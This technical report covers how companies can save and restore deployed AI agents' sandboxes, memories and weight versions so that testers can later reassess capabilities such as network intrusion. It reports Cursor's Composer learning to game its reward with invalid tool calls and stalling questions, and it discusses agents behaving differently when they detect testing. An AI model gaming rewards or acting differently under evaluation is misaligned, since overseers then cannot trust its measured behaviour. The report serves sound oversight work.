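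A poor substitute can also hide an ability. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that saved copies of websites severely limit where an agent can go, so one with an unusual but workable plan may hit a dead end. In MCP-Persona's comparison, a weaker simulator returned generic error messages where the real service returned specific ones, which deprives the agent of clues about how to fix its request. Simulated results can also cause scoring errors. *Gecko* (2026) had a language model judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The judge recognised 96.7% of the real successes when it saw results from real tools, but 91.3% with simulated results. Its ability to recognise failures did not change.

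Testers can check for some of these errors before they begin. *MIRAGE* (2026) sets two standards for a simulated service. The looser one requires responses with the same structure and status codes as the real ones, and the stricter one also requires the values that the caller reads to be correct. An intrusion test would need more than the stricter standard, since an attacker looks for responses that the designers never intended. If the real service had a security flaw in March and the simulated one doesn't reproduce it, the test can't show whether the agent would have found it.

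### Using a snapshot months later

UK AISI designed Inspect's checkpoints for recovering from crashes during a test, so by default Inspect deletes them once the evaluation finishes successfully. If a checkpoint fails, Inspect's default is to log a warning and continue. METR's platform keeps the files until someone deletes them, but a company that wanted to test its March agent in September would have to adopt a policy of keeping its snapshots and check that they work.

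The company would also have to keep whatever a checkpoint depends on but doesn't save. Inspect rebuilds the sandbox from the task's original setup and relies on the same scaffold being available. METR warns that changing the agent or the saved directories breaks a resume, but lists the model configuration among the settings that users can safely change. A resume with the wrong model could therefore run without an error, so the company needs its own record of exactly which model the agent used.

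Code changes can be just as hard to notice. Van Dongen, in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, gives the example of a tool that scores fraud risk from 0 to 10. While an agent is paused, engineers replace the tool with one that scores from 0 to 100. The agent then resumes without crashing and reads an old score of 10, the highest risk, as safe. Van Dongen works for a company that sells an alternative to checkpoints, but the problem is real. Each snapshot needs a label with the version of the code and tools it belongs to, and the company that saves the snapshots has to keep those versions.

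Another obstacle is that Inspect resumes the same task, whereas the September testers want to give the agent new ones. The saved data should still be usable. One of Inspect's storage options writes the directories to a single compressed archive, which an engineer could unpack into a new container for each of the hundred intrusion exercises. The engineer would then have to load the March messages into the scaffold and add the new task.

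The company could avoid saving running processes by saving the agent's state when none are running. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that deletes a sandbox between actions and rebuilds it later. The paper lists the conditions for doing this safely: the conversation must be stored outside the sandbox, every process must have ended, and anything the agent will need again must be in designated directories. If an agent depends on a background server or an open connection, the system keeps the sandbox running. An agent that processes invoices may well meet these conditions every night. For one that doesn't, the company would need a snapshot that includes memory. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a commercial service, E2B, that can take such a snapshot and start several sandboxes from it.

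The restored agent should also not be able to tell that it is being tested, because it might behave differently if it could. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in July the institute moved Inspect's backup files to a directory that only the administrator can read, so that agents would no longer see evidence of checkpointing. Answers from the substitute services should also be convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to rate how likely a tool's result is to have come from a simulation. Testers could use a similar check to find unconvincing answers before the agent sees them.

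Products for deployed agents already save some of what a company would need to restore an agent. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes a feature that returns files to an earlier point in a session, and Cloudflare's *Backup and restore API for Sandbox SDK* (2026) describes a way to restore a directory after days of inactivity. But a copy of the sandbox doesn't include the weekly adapter if the model runs elsewhere, and it includes the agent's 20,000 notes only if the agent keeps them in the sandbox.

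## Restoring long-term memory: Letta's agent file and hosted memory stores

Many agents keep their long-term notes outside the sandbox, in a database or in a service that another company runs. To restore the notes to an earlier state, an engineer can load a saved copy or rebuild them from a record of every change.

### Letta's agent file

Letta makes software for agents with long-term memory and publishes an open file format for saving them. An engineer can export an agent to a single file, which any Letta server can import as a new agent. The format leaves out part of the agent's memory and all of its model's weights, so the claim in Letta's *AgentFile (.af)* that the file contains "all the state required to re-create the exact same agent" is an overstatement.

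| Part of the agent | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text |
| Memory blocks | Full text |
| Messages | The whole history, with a mark on those in the model's current context |
| Tools | Source code, input formats and rules about the order of use |
| Tool settings | Values of environment variables |
| Passwords and other secrets | Blanks |
| Language model and embedding model | Names, and the limit on how much text the language model can take in |
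| Archival memory | Nothing yet; Letta plans to add it |

Memory blocks are short texts that are always in the model's context. Archival memory is a separate collection of notes, called passages, that the agent can search. The agent file format does not support passages yet, according to Letta's *Agent File (.af)*, the introduction to the format's code repository. If the invented company's agent kept its 20,000 notes as passages, a file exported on 1 March would contain none of them.

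Letta's *Exporting archival memories* provides a separate script for saving passages, the agent's stored notes. The script fetches 100 at a time by default, so 20,000 notes would take 200 requests, and the agent could change some of them before the last request. The engineers should pause the agent until they have saved both the notes and the agent file, so that the messages and notes come from the same moment.

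According to Letta's *Export Agent*, an engineer can leave every message out of an agent file, which is useful for sharing an agent without its conversations. The engineer can also export the messages of just one conversation instead of the full history. A company that wants to test its agent later should avoid both options. The blanked passwords matter less, since testers would want to give the agent dummy ones anyway.

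The file identifies the language model only by name, so the company would have to preserve the March model and its adapter separately.

### Version history in hosted memory services

An agent file preserves a past state only if someone exported it at the time. Some memory services instead save old versions automatically.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of text documents that appear to the agent as a folder of files. Google's Memory Bank keeps short facts, which it can extract from conversations and merge with the facts it already holds. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains how it records these changes. Letta's *MemFS* describes a newer Letta system that keeps memory as text files in git, a program software developers use to track every version of their code.

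| | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Letta (MemFS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an edit destroy the old text? | No | No, unless the developer has turned revisions off | No |
| How long do old versions last? | 30 days from writing; longer for recent versions of a memory that still exists | 365 days by default; the developer can change this | Documentation gives no limit |
| What if someone deletes the memory? | Old versions stay until their retention period ends | Old versions stay for up to 48 hours | Documentation doesn't cover this |
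| Who can read old versions? | Users of the API; documentation doesn't specify roles | In the web console, users with permission to list revisions | Documentation doesn't specify |
| How does an engineer restore one? | By writing the old text back | With a rollback command for one memory at a time | Documentation gives no procedure, but git can return all files to an earlier version |

Suppose the company's agent had three notes on 1 March, and it is now September. The first hasn't changed, so either Anthropic's or Google's service would still have it. The agent rewrote the second in May. Google would still have the March text if the agent wrote it less than a year ago, but Anthropic might have deleted it, because its documentation doesn't say how many versions count as recent. The agent deleted the third note in May, and neither service would still have its text.

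So the notes that survive until September are mostly those that nobody changed. This could bias a test, since the missing notes include ones that the agent later corrected or found useless. Google's service can also remove a memory automatically when new information contradicts it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes a setting that deletes memories after a fixed time, but *Memory revisions* doesn't specify whether the 48-hour window applies to memories deleted this way.

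In Anthropic's service, a process called dreaming consolidates scattered notes into a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Keeping the original helps with reassessment, but the next step advised in the documentation is to archive or delete it. Deleting a store destroys all of its versions. Archiving keeps the text but permanently prevents attaching the store to a new session, so testers would have to copy the notes into another store.

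Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a more helpful feature, in which each version records whether a person, an API key, an automated account or an agent's session made the change. Testers could use this to separate what the agent learned from what engineers wrote for it. Google's documentation describes no such record, although developers can label revisions with details such as the information's source.

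A company can avoid most of these gaps by exporting the whole store every night, and Anthropic recommends exporting any versions that a customer wants to keep for longer. At a kilobyte per note, 20,000 notes take up only 20 megabytes. Git makes it easier to restore the store to a given date because it records all the files together, so an engineer could retrieve the last version saved on 1 March instead of choosing the right version of each note. If a Letta agent runs only on a local machine, its owner has to back up the files and their history. Even a careful archive will lack some text, for example where the company has had to delete it at a user's request.

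### Rebuilding memory from a log of events

ActiveGraph, the system in *The Log is the Agent*, takes a different approach. Yohei Nakajima, who also created the early agent program BabyAGI, described it in May 2026. ActiveGraph saves every change as an event in an append-only log, which means that the software adds new events to the end and never edits old ones. An event might be a new goal, a changed rule, a tool's answer or a fact that the agent has written down. The agent's working memory is a graph of facts and the links between them, and ActiveGraph computes this graph from the log:

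*G*ₖ = *f*(*G*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

Here *e*ₖ is the *k*th event, *G*ₖ is the graph after that event, and *f* is a fixed rule for applying an event. To recover the graph of 1 March, an engineer starts with an empty graph and applies every event up to the last one on that day. If the programs that prune and merge notes also record their changes in the log, replaying it restores those changes too.

The routines that react to changes in the graph have to follow what Nakajima calls a determinism contract, so that running them again gives the same result. It imposes three conditions:

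- A routine must not read the clock, draw random numbers or create random identifiers on its own. It has to take the time from the event that triggered it, and identifiers from ActiveGraph.
- It must not contact anything outside the system except through ActiveGraph's functions for calling models and tools, which record the answers.
- It must not depend on shared data that can change between one run of the routine and the next.

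For example, a routine might delete notes more than 90 days old. On 1 March, it keeps a note from 1 February. If it reads the computer's clock, the note will look seven months old in a September replay, and the routine will try to delete it. If it uses the date in the recorded event, it will keep the note, as it did in March. ActiveGraph doesn't check for such mistakes when a developer writes the code, and they emerge only when someone runs a strict replay. It would therefore be wise to replay the log regularly, because a fault found as late as September may be hard to fix.

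Calls to a language model can't meet the contract when the agent first makes them, but a replay uses the recorded answers. So rebuilding the memory doesn't require a model, though running the rebuilt agent on a new task does.

Nakajima demonstrates the system with a program that researches three companies for an investor. The program produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and these events build a graph of 93 objects and 76 links. Two runs gave identical logs, but the demonstration takes all its model and tool answers from files that come with the software. It shows that the bookkeeping works on a small example, but it is weak evidence that a company could rebuild six months of a working agent's memory.

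This example doesn't test the problems that a long log creates. ActiveGraph can't yet save the graph partway through, so it has to replay a log of a million events from the beginning. If developers have changed the format of an event since March, they also need to convert the old events. The log in the example records the name and version of the package of routines, so the company would also have to keep the code for that version.

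Nakajima also argues that ActiveGraph could suit agents that improve themselves. Such an agent could propose a change to its own rules, apply it in a fork, and compare the results with those of the original. The fork would reuse recorded answers up to the point of the change, so trying an idea at step 150 of a 200-step run would require running only the remaining steps. He says he has not built or measured a self-improving agent, and he doesn't claim that ActiveGraph makes agents better at their tasks.

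Git is probably the safer choice for restoring notes alone, because it saves the text itself and doesn't depend on old code behaving the same way when it is rerun. An event log is more useful when testers also need the messages, rules and tool results that went with those notes.

### When the same notes give different results

Even a perfect copy of the notes may not restore the agent's behaviour. An agent with 20,000 notes can't read them all before each step, so software chooses a few. It often uses an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the agent's query in the same way and searches an index for the notes that match best. Ranking code then orders these notes and may favour newer ones.

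Changes to any of these parts can affect which notes the agent sees. A search index may miss a good match because it favors speed over accuracy. Google Cloud's *Announcing customization features for Vertex AI Memory Bank* lists the embedding model among the settings that developers can choose. Letta's script for exporting passages removes their embeddings and the settings that produced them. An agent file names an embedding model, but Letta's *Archives* describes collections of passages that have their own embedding settings, including the size of the pieces when the software splits long texts. The company would need to save those settings too.

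Here is an example with invented numbers. During an intrusion exercise, the agent searches its memory for ways into a backup server. The software returns the two notes with the highest scores, which it calculates as

score = similarity + 0.2 × 2^(−age in days/30)

The second term is a bonus for new notes, and it halves every 30 days. Three notes mention the server:

- Note A, written on 1 March: "The backup server still has its factory password." Similarity 0.62.
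- Note B, 30 days old: "Staff reach the backup server through the portal." Similarity 0.70.
- Note C, 60 days old: "The backup server is slow to accept logins on Mondays." Similarity 0.68.

| Conditions | A | B | C | Notes returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent on 1 March | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | A and B |
| Same agent, but the clock reads 1 September | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.68 | B and C |
| Notes copied into a new store, all with today's date | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.88 | B and C |
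| Another embedding model, with similarities of 0.45, 0.66 and 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.69 | B and C |

The text of the notes is the same in every row, but only the original agent learns about the factory password. A tester who made any one of the other three changes might conclude that the March agent could not have broken in. A good agent might still find note A by searching again with different words.

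Testers can prevent two of these errors by setting the restored agent's clock to 1 March and keeping the notes' original dates. Keeping the dates can be awkward in a hosted service, where writing an old note back normally creates a record with a new date. To check the whole retrieval system, testers could rerun a few hundred memory searches from the March logs on the restored store and compare the results. If the searches return different notes, the testers know something is wrong before they spend money on the exercises.

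Some agents find their notes without embeddings. Anthropic's agents open memory files with the same tools they use for other files, and Letta's MemFS puts some files in every prompt and lets the agent find the rest through a list of folders and file names. Which notes these agents read depends more on the model, the file names and the instructions in the prompt, all of which can also change. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes a routine that reorganises an agent's memory into 15 to 25 files by splitting some and merging others. An agent might look in a different place after such a reorganisation, even if every fact is still there.

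### A fresh fork for each trial

After restoring the agent, testers have to stop the test from changing it. An agent that fails the first intrusion exercise might still write down the address of the server's login page, and the same copy would then have it on the second attempt.

The errors can add up quickly. If a fresh copy of the agent passes an exercise 20% of the time, and each attempt leaves notes that add 5 percentage points to its chance of passing the next one, ten attempts on the same copy would have an average success rate of 42.5%, more than twice the March agent's rate. Notes can also lower the score, for instance if the agent records that the server never responds and stops trying. In either case, the attempts aren't independent, so the usual formula for the margin of error doesn't apply.

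The remedy is to start every trial from a new fork of the saved state. Letta's testing software does this when a developer gives it an agent file, and Letta recommends this over testing an existing agent by its identifier. Forks also let trials run at the same time. But the agent file doesn't include archival passages, so testers would need to give each fork its own copy. Several agents can share one Letta archive, and if the forks did, a note from one trial could turn up in another.

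Anthropic's stores carry the same risk, since any session attached to a store can read what the others write. The documentation lists no command for copying a store. If the testers wanted 1,500 attempts, each with its own copy of 20,000 notes, they would have to write 30 million notes. They could write far fewer by making a few copies, running one trial at a time on each, and using the version history to undo that trial's changes before the next.

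Google's service keeps each identity's memories separate, so testers could load the notes under a new identity for each trial. They should create the notes directly rather than have the service generate them from text, since generation may merge or rewrite them. Git and ActiveGraph make forking easier, because for every trial a tester can copy the files from the same saved version in Git or branch ActiveGraph's event log at the same event.

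Anthropic also lets developers attach a store as read-only, which would prevent contamination without any copying. This is fine for short questions, but in a long intrusion exercise the agent may need to write down a password it has found and look it up hours later. It couldn't save the password in a read-only store, so it might fail an exercise it could have passed in March.

Testers who also want to know how well the agent learns from repeated attempts can let one fork try the same exercise five times and keep its notes throughout. They should count the five attempts as a single trial and start the next series from the 1 March state.

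## Keeping every version of changing weights: Cursor's Composer

Saved messages, files and notes can restore an agent only if the weights it ran on still exist. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has described retraining the weights of its deployed model, Composer, several times a day based on users' reactions. Cursor's posts don't say whether it keeps the old versions, but based on the arithmetic, a company of its size could probably afford to keep them all easily.

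### How Composer learns from its users

Cursor first tried this method on Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL), which gives a model a numerical reward for each action and adjusts its weights to earn more. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. Showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

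0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to stay quiet unless it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The calculation that adjusts the weights assumes that the current version of the model made the suggestions. After each change to the weights, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect new data on how users respond. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next one. At that pace, Cursor would release more than 4,000 versions a year.

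Composer is a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. It turns the users' responses into rewards, uses these to update all of the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

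Composer has also learned behaviors that Cursor didn't want. The training process originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this second behavior by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward. Studying how the behavior developed would now require the versions from those weeks.

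### What Cursor tests and keeps

Before each release, Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests that includes CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues say the tests are meant to catch significant regressions, and their post doesn't mention testing for dangerous abilities. A version that had become better at breaking into computer networks could pass tests like these, perhaps with a higher score than the previous version. If Cursor didn't test for this ability during the five hours before release, someone would have to test a saved copy later.

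Cursor can already run such a test on a version it still has. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluations that use a pinned version of Cursor's servers and editor, so that the model runs in the same scaffold as it does for users. Cursor also saves weights at each training step to recover from crashes, and its machines can snapshot both files and memory. However, the report gives no retention period for any of these, and Cursor may delete its crash-recovery checkpoints after a run ends, as Inspect does by default.

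Testers would also need to know which version each user had. Cursor improved Composer 1.5 through A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, so the date alone may not identify the weights. Each log entry should include the version's identifier.

It is unclear how much of this system survives under Cursor's new owner. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and promised more capable models trained on SpaceX's computers. The announcement doesn't mention training from live use or what will happen to old checkpoints. According to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX has since combined the companies' product and model-development teams in its AI division. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November.

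These changes make it riskier to assume that Composer's old weights will survive, though they don't prove that anyone has deleted them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Cursor training new models from scratch, which would leave the old ones with little commercial value. Staff moving a company's systems to new hardware may leave such files behind unless a policy requires keeping them.

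### The size of the weights

A checkpoint's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The invented company's base model has 70 billion weights, so at two bytes each its checkpoint takes up 140 GB. The company has to save this checkpoint only once.

Its weekly adapter is far smaller. A LoRA adapter leaves each large table of weights, called a matrix, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones. If the original matrix takes *d*ᵢₙ numbers in and gives *d*ₒᵤₜ numbers out, an adapter of rank *r* adds

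*r*(*d*ᵢₙ + *d*ₒᵤₜ)

weights. Suppose the rank is 16, and the company adapts four square matrices of width 8,192 in each of the model's 80 layers. Each matrix then needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 extra weights, and all 320 matrices need about 84 million. At two bytes each, the adapter takes up 168 MB. A year of weekly adapters comes to 8.7 GB, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

Cursor can't save storage space this way because it changes all of Composer's weights. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model with 1.04 trillion weights. If a model had a trillion weights at one byte each, and a new version came out every five hours all year, there would be 8,760 ÷ 5 = 1,752 checkpoints a year of 1 TB each, or about 1.75 petabytes (PB). At two bytes per weight, the total would double. Cursor probably releases fewer versions than this, since five hours is its fastest pace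 and some versions presumably fail their tests.

The cost estimates in this section assume $20 per terabyte per month for ordinary cloud storage and $1 for archives that can take hours to read, and they exclude retrieval charges. Actual prices vary, and the totals change in proportion.

| Storage for one year's 1,752 versions | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at $20 per TB per month | $35,040 | $420,480 |
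| Archive, at $1 per TB per month | $1,752 | $21,024 |

These costs apply once the year is over and all the versions are in storage. During the year, storage would cost about half as much because the versions accumulate gradually. SpaceX's purchase valued Cursor at $60 billion, and a year of ordinary storage for every version would cost less than 0.001% of that.

The total would be much larger if the company also saved the optimizer state, the numbers that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. Cursor uses Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per average, that adds 8 TB to every version, or 14 PB a year. Testers don't need the optimizer state for capability tests because a model doesn't use it when answering a question or attempting an intrusion exercise. They would need it only to continue the training, for example to see what the March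 version would have learned next.

### Storing only the differences

A company can save one full checkpoint and then record only what changed in each later version. This works well for reinforcement learning because each update barely changes the stored weights.

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. A weight near 0.5 can change only in increments of about 0.004, so after an update of a millionth, the stored value almost always rounds back to what it was. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six open-weights models on software tasks and found that between 0.6% and 1.2% of the stored values changed per step during the first five training steps. On two of the models, about 2% changed per step over the next ten.

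Their system records which bits of each weight changed. If a weight changes from 0011111100000001 to 0011111100000010, the system records 0000000000000011, with a 1 for each changed bit. Flipping those two bits in the old value gives the new one exactly. Storing the numerical difference would be less reliable because rounding can make the old value plus the difference slightly wrong. In a deliberately hard case in which 3% of the values changed, the compressed record for a 120-billion-parameter model was 5.86 GB, compared with 247.2 GB for the full checkpoint.

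Cursor already produces files like these. After every training step of Composer 2, it sent its inference servers the difference between the new weights and the previous version, compressed to "a handful of gigabytes" for the whole model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) points out that Cursor hasn't fully disclosed how it encodes these differences. If a company already uploads every difference to cloud storage, it can preserve every version by keeping those files and a full starting copy.

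The savings depend on how much training happens between two saved versions.

| Source | What it compared | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, citing another report | Successive RL updates of a 1,024 GiB checkpoint | 1.98% of the full size on average |
| *BitSnap* (2025) | Later checkpoints of GPT models against a saved base | About 6% (16 times smaller) |
| *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) | Successive training checkpoints of a 6.74-billion-parameter model | 38% at best |

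A version of Composer released after five hours may include more than one training step, so it could differ from the previous version by more than the single-step figures. If each difference took up 2% of a terabyte, a year's differences would take up 35 TB. Adding a full copy every week would bring the total to 87 TB, which would cost about $1,740 a month in ordinary storage.

Compression wouldn't take long either. At the speeds that *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2025) reports for 16 processor cores, compressing a terabyte would take about six minutes and decompressing it about four.

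However, if each file records the change from the previous version, as Planarian's memory snapshots do, losing one file makes every later version unrecoverable until the next full copy. A single wrong bit can also carry forward into those versions. Weekly full copies limit the damage to about 33 versions. BitSnap instead computes several differences against the same base checkpoint, so losing one affects only one version, although the differences are likely to grow as the model moves away from the base. In either case, the company should save a hash of each complete set of weights and sometimes rebuild an old version to check that it matches its hash.

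Some methods save even more space by storing an approximation of the change. *D-QRELO* (2026) describes such a method for storing many models that share a base. If the base has size *M* and each of *K* compressed differences takes up a fraction *ρ* of that size, the total is

(1 + *ρK*)*M*

With *M* at 1 TB and an assumed *ρ* of 1%, all 1,752 versions would fit in 18.5 TB, but the rebuilt models would only approximate the originals. That makes them poorly suited to reassessment, because the changes between versions are small and are what the testers want to examine. An approximation might lose a newly learned skill or alter how often the model refuses, and nobody could measure the error without the original weights.

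Adapters benefit much less from storing differences. In a test reported in *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), about 61% of the values in a 139.5 MB adapter changed with each update. Sending only the changed values and their positions saved 16%. The invented company should keep each week's adapter in full.

### Keeping a sample of versions

The company could also keep one version a week and delete the rest. For the trillion-weight model, this would reduce a year's storage from 1,752 TB to 52 TB, and its cost from $35,040 to $1,040 a month.

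If Cursor doesn't keep every version, the one someone later wants to test may be gone. Suppose an update gives Composer an unwanted behaviour, and Cursor fixes it two days later. A weekly save has a two in seven chance, about 29%, of falling within those two days. Testers can't safely rely on the versions saved before and after, because both might lack the behaviour. If the company chose which versions to keep, it could also favour the ones that behaved well.

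A better rule would be to keep every version for 30 days, and after that only a random version from each week and any version involved in an incident or a sharp change in monitored behaviour. At one version every five hours, 30 days of versions comes to 144, or 144 TB, which costs $2,880 a month to store. The random selection would let testers estimate how common an ability was across the whole year. This rule resembles the schedule that Ezell and colleagues propose for logs. It doesn't help if an incident comes to light after four months, which is a good reason to keep the differences as well.

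### Training the model again

In principle, a company could delete the weights and recreate them when needed by repeating the training. It would have to start from a saved checkpoint with its optimizer state, then use the same data in the same order.

According to Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a trained model's weights depend on the data, code and settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions, and the hardware. Saving the random seeds isn't enough because the random numbers can also depend on how a group of computers divides up the work. Hatta concludes that repeating a training run exactly is difficult but possible, and cites an earlier study that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. He also notes that researchers have trouble reproducing large language models because retraining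 costs so much.

Composer's training would be especially hard to repeat. Cursor's training system lets engineers replace code during a run, so someone repeating the run would need to know which code was active at each moment. Small details of the arithmetic also matter. When Cursor used a faster, approximate form of division in one part of its calculations, training became unstable after roughly a hundred steps.

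The recorded data might also take up more space than the weights. If a cycle uses 5 billion tokens at four bytes each, the text alone comes to 20 GB, about the same as a 2% difference file. But the text isn't enough for an exact repeat. Composer is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks in most layers. Cursor found that its training and inference software sometimes sent the same token through different sub-networks, so the inference software records which ones it used and the training software reuses them. If each token goes through eight sub-networks in each of 60 layers, and each choice takes two bytes, the records come to 960 bytes per token, or 4.8 TB for 5 billion tokens before compression. If the live training loop keeps such records, they would take up nearly five times as much space as the new checkpoint.

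Retraining also requires the company to keep its users' code and prompts, which it may have promised to delete. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) quotes a policy that lets Cursor store this material and train on it if the user turns off Privacy Mode. According to ConductAtlas, the companies that run models for Cursor may keep their own copies only temporarily. If even a few users later have their data erased, the company can't repeat the training exactly.

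A retrained model that isn't an exact copy might still have the same success rate as the original on an intrusion test. The company could retrain the model several times and see whether the results agree. But each retrained model would learn from the original's conversations with users, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data makes the process harder to control. Without the original weights, the testers couldn't tell whether retrained models that agreed with one another also matched the original. Retraining makes more sense as a way to study how a skill developed than as a substitute for saving the model.

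### The cost for one customer and for a million

The rest of the invented company's agent state also needs storage. The estimates below cover a full year and assume that the company copies the whole memory store every night, logs 1,000 model calls a day with 100 KB of text each, and takes a weekly snapshot of the agent's machine containing 8 GB of memory and 12 GB of files. The last column assumes a million customers with equally busy agents, all using the same base model.

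| Component | One customer | A million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, saved once | 140 GB | 0.14 TB |
| Weekly adapters | 8.7 GB | 8,700 TB |
| Nightly copies of 20,000 notes | 7.3 GB | 7,300 TB |
| Logs | 36.5 GB | 36,500 TB |
| Weekly machine snapshots | 1,040 GB | 1,040,000 TB |
| Total | 1.23 TB | About 1.09 million TB |
| Monthly cost at $20 per TB | About $25 | About $22 million |

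For the single customer, machine snapshots account for 84% of the storage. The company could reduce this by taking snapshots when no programs are running and saving only the files that have changed. The base weights would then probably be the largest item. Even with a full snapshot every night, the company would pay only about $150 a month to be able to test any day's agent.

The balance is different for a provider that retrains a trillion-weight model every five hours. With one customer, the 1,752 TB of checkpoints would take up far more space than everything else. With a million customers, the checkpoints would still take up 1,752 TB because all customers share them, and storing them would cost about 3.5 cents per customer per month. The machine snapshots would then take up nearly 600 times as much space as the checkpoints.

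A provider of that size would have to choose which machines to snapshot. If it kept snapshots for a random 1% of its customers, and for any agent involved in an incident, the monthly bill for its customers' data would fall from $22 million to roughly $1.3 million. Logs would then make up more than half of the total. It could still keep every customer's adapter and notes, which together would cost about 32 cents per customer per month.

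## Getting the same output twice: Thinking Machines' experiment and its successors

A restored agent can write different text from the original even if the company saved every part of its state. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the model always take the token with the highest score, or logit. Even then, the same weights and prompt often give different text on an ordinary server, because the server rounds numbers as it adds them up.

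### Rounding and batch size

*Notes & Learnings* (2025), a programmer's notes on the problem, gives the example of adding 1,230, 23.4 and 23.4 in a 16-bit format. Between 1,024 and 2,048, this format can hold only whole numbers. Adding from left to right gives 1,253 and then 1,276. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and 1,230 plus 46.8 rounds to 1,277.

A language model does many additions for every token. Programs called kernels carry them out on a graphics processor (GPU), in an order designed to keep the GPU busy. The best order depends on how many requests the server is handling. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers, *a* to *d*, for each request. With one request, the kernel splits the numbers between two parts of the GPU and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, it can keep both parts busy without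 splitting any request, so it computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. If *a* is 1,230 and the others are 23.4, the first order gives 1,300 and the second gives 1,299 in the same 16-bit format.

Servers process users' requests in batches because handling them one at a time would waste most of the GPU's capacity. The size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so the GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when a user sends the same prompt again. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identified this as the main cause of the problem. Many engineers had attributed it to the GPU's parallel threads adding to a shared total in whatever order they finished. The lab pointed out that language models rarely use that kind of addition when they generate text, and that most kernels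 give identical results if they run twice on the same batch. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that some models with weights stored as integers gave varying results even under fixed conditions.

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If the top two scores are 18.32 and 18.31, an error of 0.02 can reverse them, but if they are 18.32 and 15.10, it can't. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, at a temperature of zero. When the prompt ran in a batch of eight, the output diverged at token 58 from the output the model gave when the prompt ran alone, but in batches of 32 and 128 the output matched. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a larger batch isn't necessarily more likely to change the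 text.

When one token in an output changes, the tokens after it usually change too, because the model is now continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a server with changing batches, generating 512 tokens per request. The two versions of each output typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. After the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

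This problem is worse for agents because their outputs are also actions. Suppose the invented company's restored agent takes 200 steps in an intrusion exercise, and at each step a rounding difference has a 1% chance of changing its command. The chance that two runs issue the same 200 commands is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A different command also gets a different reply from the network, so the next prompt differs by much more than a rounding error. Outside services can add further variation.

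### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The lab measured the effect by sending one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open-weights model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. Berkowitz's summary (2025) identifies the model as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. The lab got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which some said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and others in "New York City".

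He and colleagues then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. They had to do this for matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales numbers between layers) and attention (which lets the model draw on earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest because a kernel cuts a long text into pieces and combines the results, and in an ordinary kernel the number of pieces depends on the batch. The lab's version fixes the size of each piece instead, so with a piece size of 2,048, a text of 5,000 tokens always splits into 2,048, 2,048 and 904.

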